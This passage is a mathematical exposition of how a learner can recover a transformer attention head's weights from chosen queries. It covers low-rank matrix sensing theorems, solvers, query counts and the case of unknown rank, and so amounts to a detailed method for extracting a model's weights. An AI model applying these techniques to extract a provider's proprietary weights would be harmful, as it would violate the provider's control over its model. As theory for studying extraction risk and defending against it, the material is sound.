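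The troublesome matrix from before no longer causes a problem. Its first measurement is still about d, but this adds only d/m to the average, which is 0.1 when d = 1,000 and m = 10,000. The other measurements add about 0.64, because the average absolute value of a product of two independent standard normal numbers is 2/π. The total of 0.74 is close to what any rank-one matrix chosen in advance would give. In general, d/m is small when m is a large multiple of d, and the theorem already requires m to be of order rd.

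The bounds C_1 and C_2 can be far apart, so RUB doesn't require the measurements to preserve lengths. For example, the average absolute measurement may be one third of the length for one matrix and equal to the length for another. Cai and Zhang compensate for this looseness by requiring RUB for matrices of considerably higher rank than the one they want to recover.

### The recovery theorem

Cai and Zhang's guarantee for exact measurements has two parts. Both apply to d_1 × d_2 matrices, whether or not they are square.

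By their Theorem 2.1, nuclear norm minimisation exactly recovers every matrix of rank at most r if the fixed measurements satisfy RUB of order kr with C_2/C_1 < √k for some integer k ≥ 2.

Their Theorem 2.2 covers random measurements, where the entries of all the vectors a_i and b_i are independent standard normal numbers. For any k ≥ 2, any positive C_1 below 1/3 and any C_2 above 1, there are constants C and δ, which don't depend on d_1, d_2 or r, such that if m ≥ C r(d_1 + d_2), the chance that the measurements violate RUB of order kr for the chosen C_1 and C_2 is at most e^(−δm).

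The two parts can be combined only if k is at least 10, because C_2/C_1 must be less than √k and Theorem 2.2 requires it to be greater than 3. For example, C_1 = 0.33 and C_2 = 1.01 have a ratio of about 3.06, which is less than √10 ≈ 3.16. To recover all matrices of rank r, the proof therefore bounds the measurements of matrices of rank 10r. By Cai and Zhang's Corollary 2.1, which combines the two parts, nuclear norm minimisation recovers all matrices of rank at most r exactly from m ≥ C r(d_1 + d_2) measurements, with probability at least 1 − e^(−δm). For the score matrix, d_1 = d_2 = d, so m is of order rd. No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor, because a d × d matrix of rank r has on the order of rd degrees of freedom.

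As in the example with three entries, the proof of Theorem 2.1 starts from the null space, the set of matrices whose measurements are all zero. Nuclear norm minimisation recovers every matrix of rank at most r if and only if, for every nonzero matrix R in the null space, the r largest singular values sum to less than the rest. Suppose instead that the r largest singular values of some such R sum to at least as much as the rest.

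Cai and Zhang separate the kr largest singular values of R from the rest, the tail. Every value in the tail is small, because kr others are at least as large, and the sum of the tail is also limited. A geometric lemma therefore lets them write the tail as a weighted average of matrices of rank at most kr, each of length at most L/√k, where L is the length of the part of R with the r largest singular values. RUB then bounds the average absolute measurement of each of these matrices, and so of the tail, by C_2 L/√k. It also implies that the average absolute measurement of the part with the kr largest singular values is at least C_1 L. Because C_2/C_1 is less than √k, C_1 L is greater than C_2 L/√k, so the measurements of the tail cannot cancel those of the rest of R. The measurements of R therefore cannot all be zero, which contradicts the choice of R, so no such R exists.

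The argument uses only two properties of the average absolute measurement: it doubles when the matrix doubles, and its value for a sum of matrices is at most the sum of its values for the separate matrices. The argument does not use squared measurements, so giving them up loses little.

For Theorem 2.2, Cai and Zhang first consider one fixed matrix X. They show that the expected absolute value of a measurement lies between one third of the length of X and its full length, which gives the theorem its constants 1/3 and 1. The true range is narrower, since the expected value is 0.64 times the length for a rank-one matrix and at most about 0.80 times the length for any other. For each small number ε, the average absolute value of m measurements stays between 1/3 − 2ε − ε^2 and 1 + 2ε + ε^2 times the length, except with probability at most 2 exp(−ε^2 m). A grid argument like the one for RIP extends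 this to all matrices of rank kr at once. The grid's size is exponential in r(d_1 + d_2), so m must be at least a constant multiple of r(d_1 + d_2).

### What the theorem gives the learner

Bhattamishra and colleagues apply this result to the attention head in their Theorem 5.1. Once the learner has v and the m measurements, it finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm that fits those measurements. This recovers W and v exactly with probability at least 1 − e^(−Ω(m)), so the chance of failure falls exponentially with m.

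This probability is over the learner's random choice of probes, so it requires no assumption about how W arose. A single successful draw works for every matrix of rank at most r, so the learner can reuse the same probes on another head of the same size. The learner needs the rank bound only to choose m, because r doesn't appear in the minimisation.

Cai and Zhang also prove the result for vectors whose entries are 1 or −1 with equal probability. These probes work less well for an attention head. For example, if v = (1, 1), half of the possible vectors a give a^T v = 0, and those probes are useless.

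The theorem leaves the constant C unspecified, so a learner cannot use it to work out how many queries to send. Cai and Zhang estimated the number by simulation, using random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and counting a recovery as successful if the relative error was at most 0.0001. Recovery was reliable with slightly fewer than 5rd, or 2,500, rank-one measurements, and with about 4.5rd, or 2,250, measurements using full normal matrices. Rank-one measurements thus required only about a tenth more queries, even though they fail RIP. Both figures are well above the 975 degrees of freedom but about a quarter of the 10,000 entries. The experiments covered only matrices of up to 100 rows and columns, far smaller than the score matrices of large language models.

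Rank-one measurements also take less space to store. According to Cai and Zhang, recovering a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix of rank 10 using full matrices of normally distributed entries would require at least 45 terabytes to store the measurement matrices. For a d by d matrix, a rank-one measurement requires storing only the vectors a and b, or 2d numbers instead of d^2.

### Why a and b must be independent

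Much of the literature on rank-one measurements uses the same vector on both sides and measures a^T X a. The main motivation is phase retrieval, a problem in X-ray crystallography and astronomy. A detector records the squared magnitude of a signal's inner product with a known vector a, which loses the sign or phase. For a real signal x, the measurement is (a^T x)^2. This is quadratic in x but linear in the rank-one matrix xx^T, because it equals a^T (xx^T) a.

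Kueng, Rauhut and Terstiege (2014), in *Low rank matrix recovery from rank one measurements*, extended this approach from rank one to rank r. They prove that m ≥ C rd measurements with standard normal vectors allow nuclear norm minimisation to recover all symmetric matrices of rank at most r, with a failure probability that again falls exponentially with m. If the vectors come from certain finite sets, called 4-designs, that imitate the normal distribution, their bound rises to C rd log d. *Stable low-rank matrix recovery via null space properties* (2015) derives guarantees for symmetric rank-one measurements from conditions on the null space, without RIP. *Quantitative Universality of Approximate Message Passing for Rank-One Quadratic Sensing* (2026) gives conditions under which accuracy results for one iterative recovery algorithm carry over from Gaussian substitutes to such rank-one measurements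 with their mean subtracted.

The score matrix W = K^T Q is generally not symmetric, but the measurements a^T W a depend only on its symmetric part, W_s = (W + W^T)/2. As Cai and Zhang point out, a^T W a always equals a^T W_s a. No number of these measurements can therefore distinguish W from its transpose, even though the two can give different attention. For example, if both rows of W are (0.25, 1), the transpose has rows (0.25, 0.25) and (1, 1). When the learner sends (1, 1) followed by (0, 1), the first token gets 73% of the attention under W and 56% under the transpose.

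A learner would take such measurements by setting a = b, which means sending the token 2b followed by b. Combining several answers doesn't help, because every combination depends only on the symmetric part W_s. For a d by d matrix, d(d − 1)/2 of the d^2 unknowns cannot be determined from these measurements. W_s can also have twice the rank of W. In the example, W has rank one but W_s, with rows (0.25, 0.625) and (0.625, 1), has rank two.

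Choosing b as another fixed linear function of a, say b = Ma, does not solve the problem, because the measurement becomes a^T (WM) a, which depends only on the symmetric part of WM. The shifted first token a + b makes it possible to draw b independently of a, which removes this restriction.

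## Computing the matrix from the measurements

Once a learner has sent enough probes, only one matrix of rank at most r fits the answers, but the learner still has to find it. Score matrices are much larger than the 100 by 100 matrices in Cai and Zhang's simulations, where 5rd measurements were enough. At that rate, a score matrix with d = 4096 and r = 128 gives the learner about 2.6 million equations a_k^T W b_k = t_k for the 16.8 million entries of W. The choice of solver matters at this size, and a learner who picks the probes to suit the solver can finish the computation on a laptop.

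### Nuclear norm minimisation

Bhattamishra and colleagues minimise the nuclear norm over all matrices that satisfy the m equations defined by the vectors a_k and b_k and the numbers t_k. Because the problem is convex, any local minimum is also a global minimum.

Standard solvers require the problem in the form of a semidefinite program, which minimises a linear function of a symmetric matrix, subject to linear equations and the condition that the matrix has no negative eigenvalues. The learner adds two unknown symmetric d by d matrices, Y and Z, and places them on the diagonal of a 2d by 2d matrix, with W in the top right block and W^T in the bottom left. The program minimises half the sum of the diagonal entries of Y and Z. For a given W, this minimum equals the nuclear norm of W. When d = 1, for example, the eigenvalue condition means that y and z are not negative and yz ≥ w^2, so the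 smallest possible value of (y + z)/2 is |w|, the only singular value.

Algorithms solve semidefinite programs in polynomial time, but the time and memory they need still grow quickly with the size of the problem. At d = 4096, the program has 33.6 million unknowns, half of them in W. General-purpose interior-point solvers, which give very accurate answers, solve a system of m linear equations in m unknowns at every step. With m = 2.6 million measurements, the matrix of that system has about 7 trillion entries and takes 55 terabytes in double precision.

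Simpler iterative solvers avoid this system. Singular value thresholding (SVT), for example, alternates between correcting the current guess to fit the measurements better and shrinking its singular values. Each round requires the largest singular values of a 4096 by 4096 matrix and their singular vectors. Computing all the singular values and vectors takes on the order of d^3, or 69 billion, operations. Computing the m measurements of a full d by d guess takes another md^2, or 44 trillion, multiplications. Such methods often need hundreds of rounds.

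In 2024, Qin, Song and Zhang gave an algorithm that finds a matrix fitting m rank-one measurements to within δ, without assuming the matrix has low rank. It takes time of order m^(3/2) d^2/δ, ignoring logarithmic factors. This doesn't solve the learner's problem, because many matrices can fit the measurements and only the low rank singles out W.

### Thin factors

Every matrix of rank at most r equals UV^T for some U and V, each with d rows and r columns. Factored methods solve for U and V without writing out W. For d = 4096 and r = 128, the two factors together have a sixteenth as many entries as W. The learner has to supply r, and the problem is no longer convex, because the unknowns in U multiply those in V.

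Alternating minimisation solves for one factor at a time. When V is fixed, a_k^T U V^T b_k is linear in U, so the learner can find the best U by least squares. The learner then fixes U, solves for V in the same way, and repeats.

For example, suppose both rows of W are (0.25, 1) and the learner has measured every entry except the bottom right one. Since r = 1, W = uv^T for two vectors u and v. The learner starts with v = (1, 1), so the first row of uv^T is (u_1, u_1). The best fit to (0.25, 1) is u_1 = 0.625, and the one known entry of the second row gives u_2 = 0.25. Solving for v with this u gives about (0.48, 1.6), so the first guess for the missing entry is u_2 v_2 = 0.25 × 1.6 = 0.4. The next three rounds give 0.84, 0.93 and 0.97, and the guesses continue to approach the correct value, 1.

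*Low-rank Matrix Completion using Alternating Minimization* (2012) gave the first guarantees that alternating minimisation reaches the global optimum, but its proof for matrix sensing assumed RIP, which rank-one probes don't satisfy. *Provable Inductive Matrix Completion* (2013) proved that if the probe vectors a_k and b_k are independent and normal, alternating minimisation recovers any fixed matrix of rank r from a number of measurements nearly linear in d. The probability of failure for each matrix is at most 1/(2d)^100, so the learner can safely reuse the probes on other heads. *Efficient Matrix Sensing Using Rank-1 Gaussian Measurements* (Zhong, Jain and Dhillon, 2015) proved exact recovery from such probes for both alternating minimisation and nuclear norm minimisation.

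Guarantees for factored methods usually require a number of measurements that grows at least as fast as r^2, while those for nuclear norm minimisation require a number proportional to r. With r = 128 and d = 4096, r^2 d is 67 million, four times the number of entries in W, so a bound of that form is useless here. Gradient descent on the factors now has a guarantee as good as the one for nuclear norm minimisation, but only for symmetric matrices without negative eigenvalues, measured with full matrices of normally distributed entries. A score matrix is generally not of this kind, and its measurements have rank one. In practice, factored methods may need far fewer measurements than the proofs require.

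The starting point also matters, because a non-convex problem can have poor local solutions. A common method is to average t_k a_k b_k^T over all the measurements and start from the singular vectors for the average's r largest singular values. Since t_k = a_k^T W b_k, each term equals (a_k a_k^T) W (b_k b_k^T). If the a_k and b_k are independent standard normal vectors, the expected value of each bracket is the identity matrix, so the expected value of the average is W. *Alternating minimization for generalized rank one matrix sensing* (2022) studies random starting points for an unknown matrix of rank one. Its analysis uses fresh measurements in every round, which for an attention head would mean sending new queries each time.

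Computing all the measurements of UV^T takes about 2mrd, or 2.7 trillion, multiplications, a sixteenth as many as for a full matrix. The factors take little memory, but the vectors a_k and b_k contain 21 billion numbers, or about 170 gigabytes in double precision. Instead of storing them, a learner can regenerate them from a random seed when needed.

### Measuring rows and columns

A learner who can choose a and b freely can choose measurements that give W by a formula. The learner takes two bases of the whole space, a_1, ..., a_d and b_1, ..., b_d, and defines M_ij = a_i^T W b_j. If a_i = e_i and b_j = e_j, then M = W. In general, M = A^T W B, where the columns of A and B are the basis vectors, so a learner who knows M can compute W = (A^T)^(-1) M B^(-1).

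The learner measures M_ij only where i or j is at most r, which covers the first r rows and the first r columns. For d = 4096 and r = 128, this leaves 94% of M unmeasured. If W has rank r and the r by r corner block M[1:r,1:r] is invertible, the measured entries determine the rest:

M = M[:,1:r] M[1:r,1:r]^(-1) M[1:r,:].

Here M[:,1:r] is the first r columns of M, and M[1:r,:] is the first r rows. This row-and-column reconstruction is also called CUR or generalised Nyström.

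For the proof, let C be the corner block, E the rest of the measured rows, F the rest of the measured columns and G the unmeasured block. The top r rows of M are then [C E] and the remaining rows are [F G].

1. A and B are invertible, so M has the same rank as W, namely r.
2. The top r rows are linearly independent, because the rows of C already are. Since M has rank r, every other row is a linear combination of these r rows. There is therefore a matrix X with F = XC and G = XE.
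3. C is invertible, so X = FC^(-1), and therefore G = FC^(-1)E.

Multiplying out the formula gives C, E and F in the measured positions and FC^(-1)E in the unmeasured block, as required.

In the example with both rows equal to (0.25, 1), the corner block is 0.25 and the other measured entries are 1 and 0.25. The missing entry is therefore 0.25 × (1/0.25) × 1 = 1. The formula gives this value in one step, whereas alternating minimisation approaches it over many rounds.

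If the rank of W is lower than r, C has no inverse. The learner can instead use the pseudoinverse C†, which inverts the nonzero singular values and leaves the others at zero. Zheng and colleagues prove that the formula still holds if C has the same rank as W. As before, F = XC and G = XE for some X. The columns of E are combinations of the columns of C, so E = CY for some Y. A pseudoinverse satisfies CC†C = C, so FC†E = XCC†CY = XCY = XE = G.

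An unlucky choice of vectors can make the rank of C too low. For example, if the bottom right entry of W is its only nonzero entry and the learner uses the vectors e_i, every measurement is zero and the formula returns the zero matrix. Wagner and Zuk (2015) proved in *Low-Rank Matrix Recovery from Row-and-Column Affine Measurements* that random normal combinations of rows and columns avoid this problem with probability one for any given matrix. The learner can often confirm the result by checking that C is invertible. The head dimension guarantees that W has rank at most r, so if C is invertible, W has rank exactly r and the reconstruction is correct.

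A learner needs measurements of both rows and columns. Wagner and Zuk point out that a learner who has measured every row but one of a rank-one matrix knows the last row only up to a constant factor. For other patterns of missing entries, the condition on C has a more general form. According to *Uniqueness of Low Rank Matrix Completion and Schur Complement* (2022), if the missing entries form a staircase and the rank is known, whether the completion is unique depends only on the submatrices at the staircase's corners.

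For an attention head, every a_i^T v must again be nonzero. If any of these products is zero, the learner can adjust the corresponding a_i as in column-by-column recovery.

Inverting C takes on the order of r^3 operations (2 million), and filling in M takes about rd^2 (2 billion). The number of measurements, 2rd − r^2, equals the number of degrees of freedom of a rank-r matrix.

### Why nuclear norm minimisation fails on rows and columns

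Nuclear norm minimisation gives the wrong answer in the same example. It fills in 0.25, as it does when only the top right entry is missing, because that gives a nuclear norm of 1.25, while the correct value, 1, gives 1.458.

Cai, Cai and Zhang (2015), in *Structured Matrix Completion with Applications to Genomic Data Integration*, met this problem when they combined genetic studies that had measured different sets of markers, which left whole blocks of data missing. They worked out how nuclear norm minimisation completes a matrix of ones. If the learner measures the first k rows and columns of a d by d matrix, the method fills every missing entry with the smaller of k/(d − k) and 1. For d = 4096 and k = 128, it fills in 0.032 instead of 1. The completed matrix is correct only when k is at least d/2, which requires measuring at least three quarters of the entries.

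Cai and colleagues also prove that the same failure occurs with high probability for products of two random normal matrices. *Exact Error in Matrix Completion* (2024) derives equations for the size of the error when blocks are missing, including for matrices that are only approximately low-rank. Its simulations closely match the equations.

None of this contradicts Cai and Zhang's recovery theorem, because the theorem requires every pair a_k, b_k to be independent of the others, and row-and-column measurements reuse the same few vectors. As a result, the measurements are all zero for a matrix M whose only nonzero entry is in the unmeasured block. M has rank one, so the measurements cannot satisfy RUB. M also violates the null space condition, because its largest singular value is greater than the sum of the rest, which is zero. A learner who plans to use nuclear norm minimisation therefore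 has to choose probes that suit that method.

### Noise in the corner block

The formula divides by the corner block, so it can magnify measurement errors. If the learner measures the corner of the example as 0.26 instead of 0.25, the computed entry is 0.96 instead of 1, so an error of 0.01 becomes an error of almost 0.04. For larger matrices, small singular values of C can magnify errors because they become large singular values of C^(-1).

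Better vectors can make the result less sensitive to measurement errors. With a_1 = (1, 1), a_2 = (0, 1), b_1 = (0, 1) and b_2 = (1, 0), the corner is 2 and the other two measurements are 1 and 0.5. The unmeasured number is then 1 × 0.5/2 = 0.25. An error of 0.01 in the corner changes it by only about 0.001.

A learner who doesn't know in advance which vectors are good can measure more than r rows and columns. Zheng and colleagues measure up to 2r of each and keep only the r largest singular values of the corner block before inverting it. When the rank is unknown, Cai and colleagues rotate the measured rows and columns so that the most important directions come first, then shrink the rotated corner block until they can invert it safely.

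Wagner and Zuk's solver, called SVLS for singular value least squares, avoids inverting the corner block altogether:

1. From k measured columns Wb_1, ..., Wb_k, it computes the r orthonormal directions that best capture them. These form the columns of a matrix U.
2. Apart from noise, every column of W is a combination of these directions, so W = UY for some unknown r by d matrix Y.
3. The k measured rows satisfy a_i^T W = a_i^T U Y. These are linear equations for Y, which SVLS solves by least squares.

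It then repeats the calculation with rows and columns exchanged and keeps whichever answer fits the measurements better.

In step 3, SVLS only has to invert the matrix formed from the products a_i^T U, which does not depend on the singular values of W. With random normal vectors a_i, this is a k by r matrix of independent normal entries. For k = 4r and large r, its largest singular value is only about three times its smallest. The corner block, however, has small singular values if W does.

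Wagner and Zuk bound the error when each measurement has normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ. If k is at least 4r and at least 40, the error in W, measured as a length, is at most a constant times τ√(dr/k) with high probability. Measuring four times as many rows and columns therefore halves the bound.

A learner who can wait for the column measurements before choosing the rows can simplify step 3 further by using the columns of U as the vectors a_i, provided none of them is orthogonal to v. The measured rows are then the rows of Y, so no inversion is needed. Using random vectors instead lets the learner prepare all the probes in advance.

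### Speed and accuracy in simulations

Wagner and Zuk compared SVLS with SVT and with OptSpace, a factored method that starts from a singular value decomposition and continues with gradient descent. They first gave all three solvers noisy rows and columns of 100 by 100 matrices of rank 3. SVT failed on every matrix and OptSpace on many, while SVLS performed well on all of them.

They then ran SVT and OptSpace on single entries at random positions, the measurements those solvers are designed for, and ran SVLS on the same number of entries in complete rows and columns. The table shows some of their results for 1000 by 1000 matrices. Each cell gives the length of the error relative to the length of the matrix, followed by the running time.

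| Rank | Entries measured | Relative noise | SVLS | OptSpace | SVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120,156 | 1% | 0.006, 0.15 s | 0.004, 20.8 s | 0.007, 18.7 s |
| 20 | 59,100 | 1% | 0.029, 0.12 s | 0.97, 25.6 s | 0.76, 4.4 s |
| 50 | 391,600 | 10% | 0.081, 0.7 s | 0.05, 1,200 s | 0.069, 13 s |

At rank 20, the number of measured entries is only about 1.5 times the 39,600 degrees of freedom, and no solver except SVLS comes close to the correct matrix. With more measurements, the other solvers are about as accurate as SVLS or somewhat better, but they take roughly 20 to 1,700 times as long.

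These tests used individual entries, whereas an attention head allows any a and b. Wagner and Zuk compared SVLS, using random normal combinations of rows and columns, with nuclear norm minimisation, using measurements from full matrices of random normal entries. On 100 by 100 matrices of rank 2, SVLS was more accurate at all three noise levels tested. They did not test independent rank-one probes, so the experiment doesn't directly compare SVLS with the method of Bhattamishra and colleagues.

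If the learner can choose the probes, measuring rows and columns works better for a matrix the size of a real score matrix, preferably with some extra measurements and a solver like SVLS. A learner who has only answers to independent random probes and cannot send more still needs nuclear norm minimisation or a factored method, because those answers don't contain complete rows or columns.

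## How many queries are needed, and under what conditions

The number of queries depends on d, r and the solver. For random probes and nuclear norm minimisation, the guarantee in Theorem 5.1 of Bhattamishra and colleagues gives the number only up to a constant. The count is exact for row-and-column reconstruction.

### What Theorem 5.1 guarantees

By the theorem, if v is nonzero and W has rank at most r, a randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers both exactly from d + m queries, where m is of order rd. The algorithm fails with probability at most e^(−Ω(m)).

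By the theorem, m = 2Crd measurements are enough, and the chance of failure is at most e^(−δm), where C and δ are unspecified constants from Cai and Zhang. Whether the method saves any queries depends on C. The value of δ hardly matters, because with a million measurements even δ = 0.0001 makes the chance of failure at most e^(−100).

The learner must know d and an upper bound on the rank, must receive exact outputs, and must be able to submit any real vector. It needs no bound on the size of W or v. It can choose all d + m queries before seeing any outputs.

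A single successful draw of probes works for every W of rank at most r. However, any draw fails for some value vectors v, because each a_k fails when v is orthogonal to it. Such a failure has probability zero if v is fixed before the draw.

When outputs are exact, the learner can check the recovery with one extra query. If the computed matrix differs from W, the difference D is nonzero, and a new random probe gives a^T D b ≠ 0 with probability one, so the computed matrix predicts the wrong output for that probe.

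### Comparing the counts

The table compares how many measurements of W each method needs at d = 4096 and r = 128. Every method needs another 4,096 queries for v.

| Method | Formula | Measurements | Share of d^2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column by column | d^2 | 16,777,216 | 100% |
| Nuclear norm, Theorem 5.1 | 2Crd | C × 1,048,576 | C × 6.25% |
| Nuclear norm, rate from simulations | 5rd | 2,621,440 | 16% |
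| Row-and-column reconstruction | r(2d − r) | 1,032,192 | 6.2% |

Nuclear norm minimisation needs fewer queries than column-by-column recovery only if C is below d/(2r), which is 16 here. In Cai and Zhang's simulations with rank-one measurements, slightly fewer than 5rd measurements were enough, so C was about 2.5. If that rate also holds for much larger matrices, nuclear norm minimisation would need less than a sixth as many queries as column-by-column recovery.

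Their proof gives no such assurance at this size. The grid argument covers matrices of rank 10r, which have 8.8 million degrees of freedom here. Its failure bound for a single matrix, 2 exp(−ε^2 m), is useful only for ε below 0.155, because the lower bound on the average measurement is not positive above that. Even if the grid has just e points per degree of freedom, making the failure probabilities add up to less than one requires m to be about 8.8 million divided by 0.155^2, or 370 million, which is 22 times d^2. By the same calculation, with r = 128 the proof shows no saving until d exceeds about 100,000. A sharper proof might require far fewer measurements, but for the sizes of current models the evidence for a small C comes from simulations.

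Eldar and colleagues cite proofs for measurements that use full matrices of independent normal numbers. With these, nuclear norm minimisation recovers one fixed matrix of rank r from 6rd measurements, or slightly fewer at 6rd − 3r^2, and every matrix of rank r from 16rd. They also cite numerical results suggesting that about 4rd − 2r^2 measurements, twice the matrix's degrees of freedom, are enough for a fixed matrix. At d = 4096 and r = 128, the proofs require 3.1 million measurements for a fixed matrix and 8.4 million for all matrices, while the numerical estimate is 2.1 million. An attention head can't supply such measurements efficiently, but rank-one probes needed only about a tenth more measurements in Cai and Zhang's direct comparison. Their constant C is unlikely to be anywhere near 16.

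The low-rank saving is largest in layers with many heads. For multi-head attention, Bhattamishra and colleagues set the number of heads to H = d/r, so the break-even value of C, d/(2r), is half the number of heads. Under this convention, a layer with only one head would have r = d and no low-rank structure to exploit. Theorem 5.1, however, covers only a single head with a small r. Kim and Kim have a low-rank variant for H heads that uses O(Hrd) queries under additional matrix-recovery assumptions.

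### One matrix or all of them

The counts also depend on whether the same probes must work for every matrix. For recovering all matrices of rank r with the same probes, Eldar and colleagues give a figure of 4r(d − r) full normal measurements when r is at most d/2. At d = 4096 and r = 128, this is 2,031,616 measurements, almost twice the number of degrees of freedom.

The difference between two such matrices has rank at most 2r, and their proof uses a counting argument to show that no nonzero difference makes every measurement zero. Scaled to length 1, the matrices of rank 2r form a surface of dimension D = 4r(d − r) − 1. A grid on this surface with spacing ε has about (1/ε)^D points. For each point, the chance that all m measurements lie within about ε of zero is roughly ε^m, ignoring logarithms. The chance that this happens at any grid point is therefore at most about ε^(m − D), which goes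 to zero with ε when m is at least D + 1 = 4r(d − r).

Rank-one probes do not quite meet one condition of this theorem, which is that a measurement of any matrix of length 1 falls within ε of zero with probability at most a constant times ε. When the matrix X has rank one, the measurement a^T X b is a product of two independent normal numbers, and it falls within ε of zero with probability of order ε log(1/ε). The argument still works, because as ε goes to zero, the factor ε^(m − D) shrinks faster than the logarithmic factor grows.

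Rong, Wang and Xu (2017), in *Almost Everywhere Matrix Recovery*, study rank-one measurements directly. For r up to d/2, they prove that fewer than r(2d − r) measurements can't determine almost every matrix of rank r, while a generic choice of more than r(2d − r) can. "Almost every" leaves out a set of lower dimension, and "generic" means that random vectors with continuous distributions work with probability one. The threshold is the same for full measurement matrices, so restricting them to rank one doesn't raise it.

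A 2 by 2 example shows why the learner needs one more generic measurement than there are degrees of freedom. Let both rows of W be (0.25, 1), so W has rank one and three degrees of freedom. Suppose the learner measures W_12 = 1, W_21 = 0.25 and, with a = b = (1, 1), the sum of all four entries, 2.5. The diagonal entries must add up to 1.25, and their product must equal W_12 W_21 = 0.25 because W has rank one. They are therefore the roots of a quadratic, 0.25 and 1, so the diagonal could be (0.25, 1) or (1, 0.25). Both matrices have rank one and fit all three measurements, so the learner needs a fourth to choose between them.

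Measuring the first row and column (W_11, W_12 and W_21) instead avoids the ambiguity, because the rank condition becomes 0.25 × W_22 = 0.25, a linear equation with one solution. This is why row-and-column reconstruction succeeds with exactly r(2d − r) measurements. It fails when the corner block has lower rank than W, so one fixed set of vectors can't recover every matrix.

A learner rarely needs that stronger guarantee. A method that recovers each fixed matrix with probability one also recovers any finite list of heads with probability one, provided the weights don't depend on the probes. The stronger guarantee would matter if a provider could see the probes and then choose weights that they fail to recover.

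Eldar and colleagues conjectured that 4r(d − r) is the minimum for recovering all real matrices. *Signal Recovery on Algebraic Varieties Using Linear Samples* (2025) proves this for complex matrices with r at most d/2, and for real matrices when d = 2r + 1 or d − r is a power of two. A counterexample shows that the conjecture fails for real matrices in general. With d = 4096 and r = 128, neither condition for real matrices holds, since d − r is 3968, so these results leave the exact minimum open.

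### Could a cleverer query do better?

Candès and Plan's lower bound of r(2d − r) applies to a fixed set of linear measurements. An actual learner has more freedom because it can choose each query after seeing earlier answers and can send long sequences, whose outputs depend nonlinearly on W.

A learner that chooses its linear measurements adaptively still needs at least rd of them to recover every matrix of rank at most r. *Accurate low-rank matrix recovery from a small number of linear measurements* (2009) points out that the matrices that share a fixed r-dimensional row space form a linear space of dimension rd. Any set of fewer than rd measurements therefore gives only zeros for some nonzero matrix in this space. If W is the zero matrix, an adaptive learner sees only zeros and chooses its probes accordingly. Some nonzero matrix also gives only zeros on those probes, so the learner would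 choose the same probes for it and could not tell the two matrices apart.

A similar argument covers every kind of value query, because the head's output varies smoothly with its weights. The pairs (W, v) with W of rank r form a surface of dimension r(2d − r) + d. All candidates receive the same first query, and for some answer, the remaining candidates form a surface with at most one dimension fewer. Those candidates all receive the same next query, so the same reasoning applies at each step. If the learner makes fewer than r(2d − r) + d queries, then for some weights, infinitely many candidates still fit all the answers.

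Row-and-column reconstruction uses exactly this many queries, including the d queries for v. At d = 4096 and r = 128, the total is 1,036,288. No learner can guarantee exact recovery of arbitrary real weights with fewer queries.

The argument breaks down if the weights can take only certain values, because an exact real number can carry an unlimited amount of information. Suppose the learner knows that every entry of W is a whole number from 0 to 9, and W has rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). With a = (0.001, 0.01) and b = (1, 100), the measurement is

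a^T W b = 0.001 × 3 + 0.01 × 6 + 0.1 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 2.163.

The digits 2, 1, 6 and 3 are the four entries of W, so one query has recovered the whole matrix, even though this rank-one matrix has three degrees of freedom. For a larger matrix of single-digit entries, the learner would need one digit of accuracy per entry.

Computers store weights with limited precision, so in principle this loophole applies to real models. At 16 bits per number, the matrices K and Q for d = 4096 and r = 128 take up 16.8 million bits. About 262,000 queries with 64-bit answers could supply that many bits, roughly a quarter of the queries needed for row-and-column reconstruction. But the learner would have to extract useful information from every bit of every answer, and the methods described so far don't try to do that.

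The limit also assumes that each query returns one number. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) reports 0.26 to 0.47 queries per parameter for the largest blocks tested. This is consistent with the limit because a transformer block outputs vectors, so each query can return many numbers.

### When the rank is unknown

The rank is at most the head dimension, but the learner may not know the head dimension, and the actual rank may be lower. With nuclear norm minimisation, the learner can start with a small guess for r, send the number of probes needed for that rank, solve for W and test the result on a fresh probe. If the prediction is wrong, the learner doubles the guess and sends more probes, keeping the earlier ones. This takes at most twice as many measurements as it would if the learner knew the rank, because the last guess is less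 than twice the true rank.

When the learner recovers W from rows and columns, finding the rank first takes few extra measurements. The learner draws random vectors a_1, a_2, ... and b_1, b_2, ... and measures a growing square block with entries a_i^T W b_j. With probability one, a k by k block is invertible as long as k is at most the rank of W, so the size of the first block that isn't invertible is one more than the rank. For a matrix of rank 128, this happens at 129 by 129, after 16,641 measurements. The learner can reuse most of them as the corner block, so finding the rank adds only 257 measurements to the 1,032,192 needed for recovery.

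If the rank turns out to be 64, row-and-column reconstruction needs 520,192 measurements. A learner who relied on the head dimension alone would have made nearly twice as many.

When the answers are inexact, no block is exactly singular and no prediction is exactly right, so the learner has to compare the sizes of errors. Cai and Zhang compare errors by cross-validation to choose how closely the solution must fit noisy measurements. They repeatedly set aside some measurements and solve with the rest, then keep the setting that best predicts the measurements they set aside. In their simulations, this did at least as well as settings based on the true noise level.

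### When the matrix is only approximately low-rank

A matrix with rank 128 may have only a few large singular values. A learner who can tolerate a small error might then save queries by treating the rank as lower than it is.

Some evidence suggests that trained attention heads have this structure. *Inductive Bias and Spectral Properties of Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which the singular values of query and key matrices fall off quickly. One found this pattern in Meta's LLaMA models both after pretraining and after fine-tuning.

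Weight decay, which is standard in training and penalises the squares of the weights, may explain this. Suppose K and Q are single numbers k and q with product w. The smallest possible value of (k^2 + q^2)/2 is then |w|, which is the nuclear norm of a 1 by 1 matrix. For matrices, the corresponding minimum is the nuclear norm of W = K^T Q. Training with weight decay therefore penalises the same quantity that the learner minimises to recover W, and pushes small singular values towards zero.

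Boncoraglio and colleagues analyse this effect in a simplified head whose query and key matrices are equal, trained on synthetic, normally distributed data. They predict that some singular values become exactly zero, based on calculations supported by a proof sketch and simulations. They also find that training the product directly with a penalty on its squared entries, which does not favour low rank, gives much worse predictions. Real heads have separate K and Q and see far less regular data, so this analysis explains the tendency but does not show how many singular values can be dropped from a given head.

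If the assumed rank r is too low, the recovery error depends on the singular values left out. Cai and Zhang's Proposition 2.1 bounds this error for nuclear norm minimisation with on the order of rd rank-one measurements. When the answers are exact, the length of the error is at most a constant times T/√r, where T is the sum of all singular values after the r largest. If W has rank at most r, T is zero and the recovery is exact. Candès and Plan also bound the error for full normal measurements when the matrix is full-rank but close to a low-rank one.

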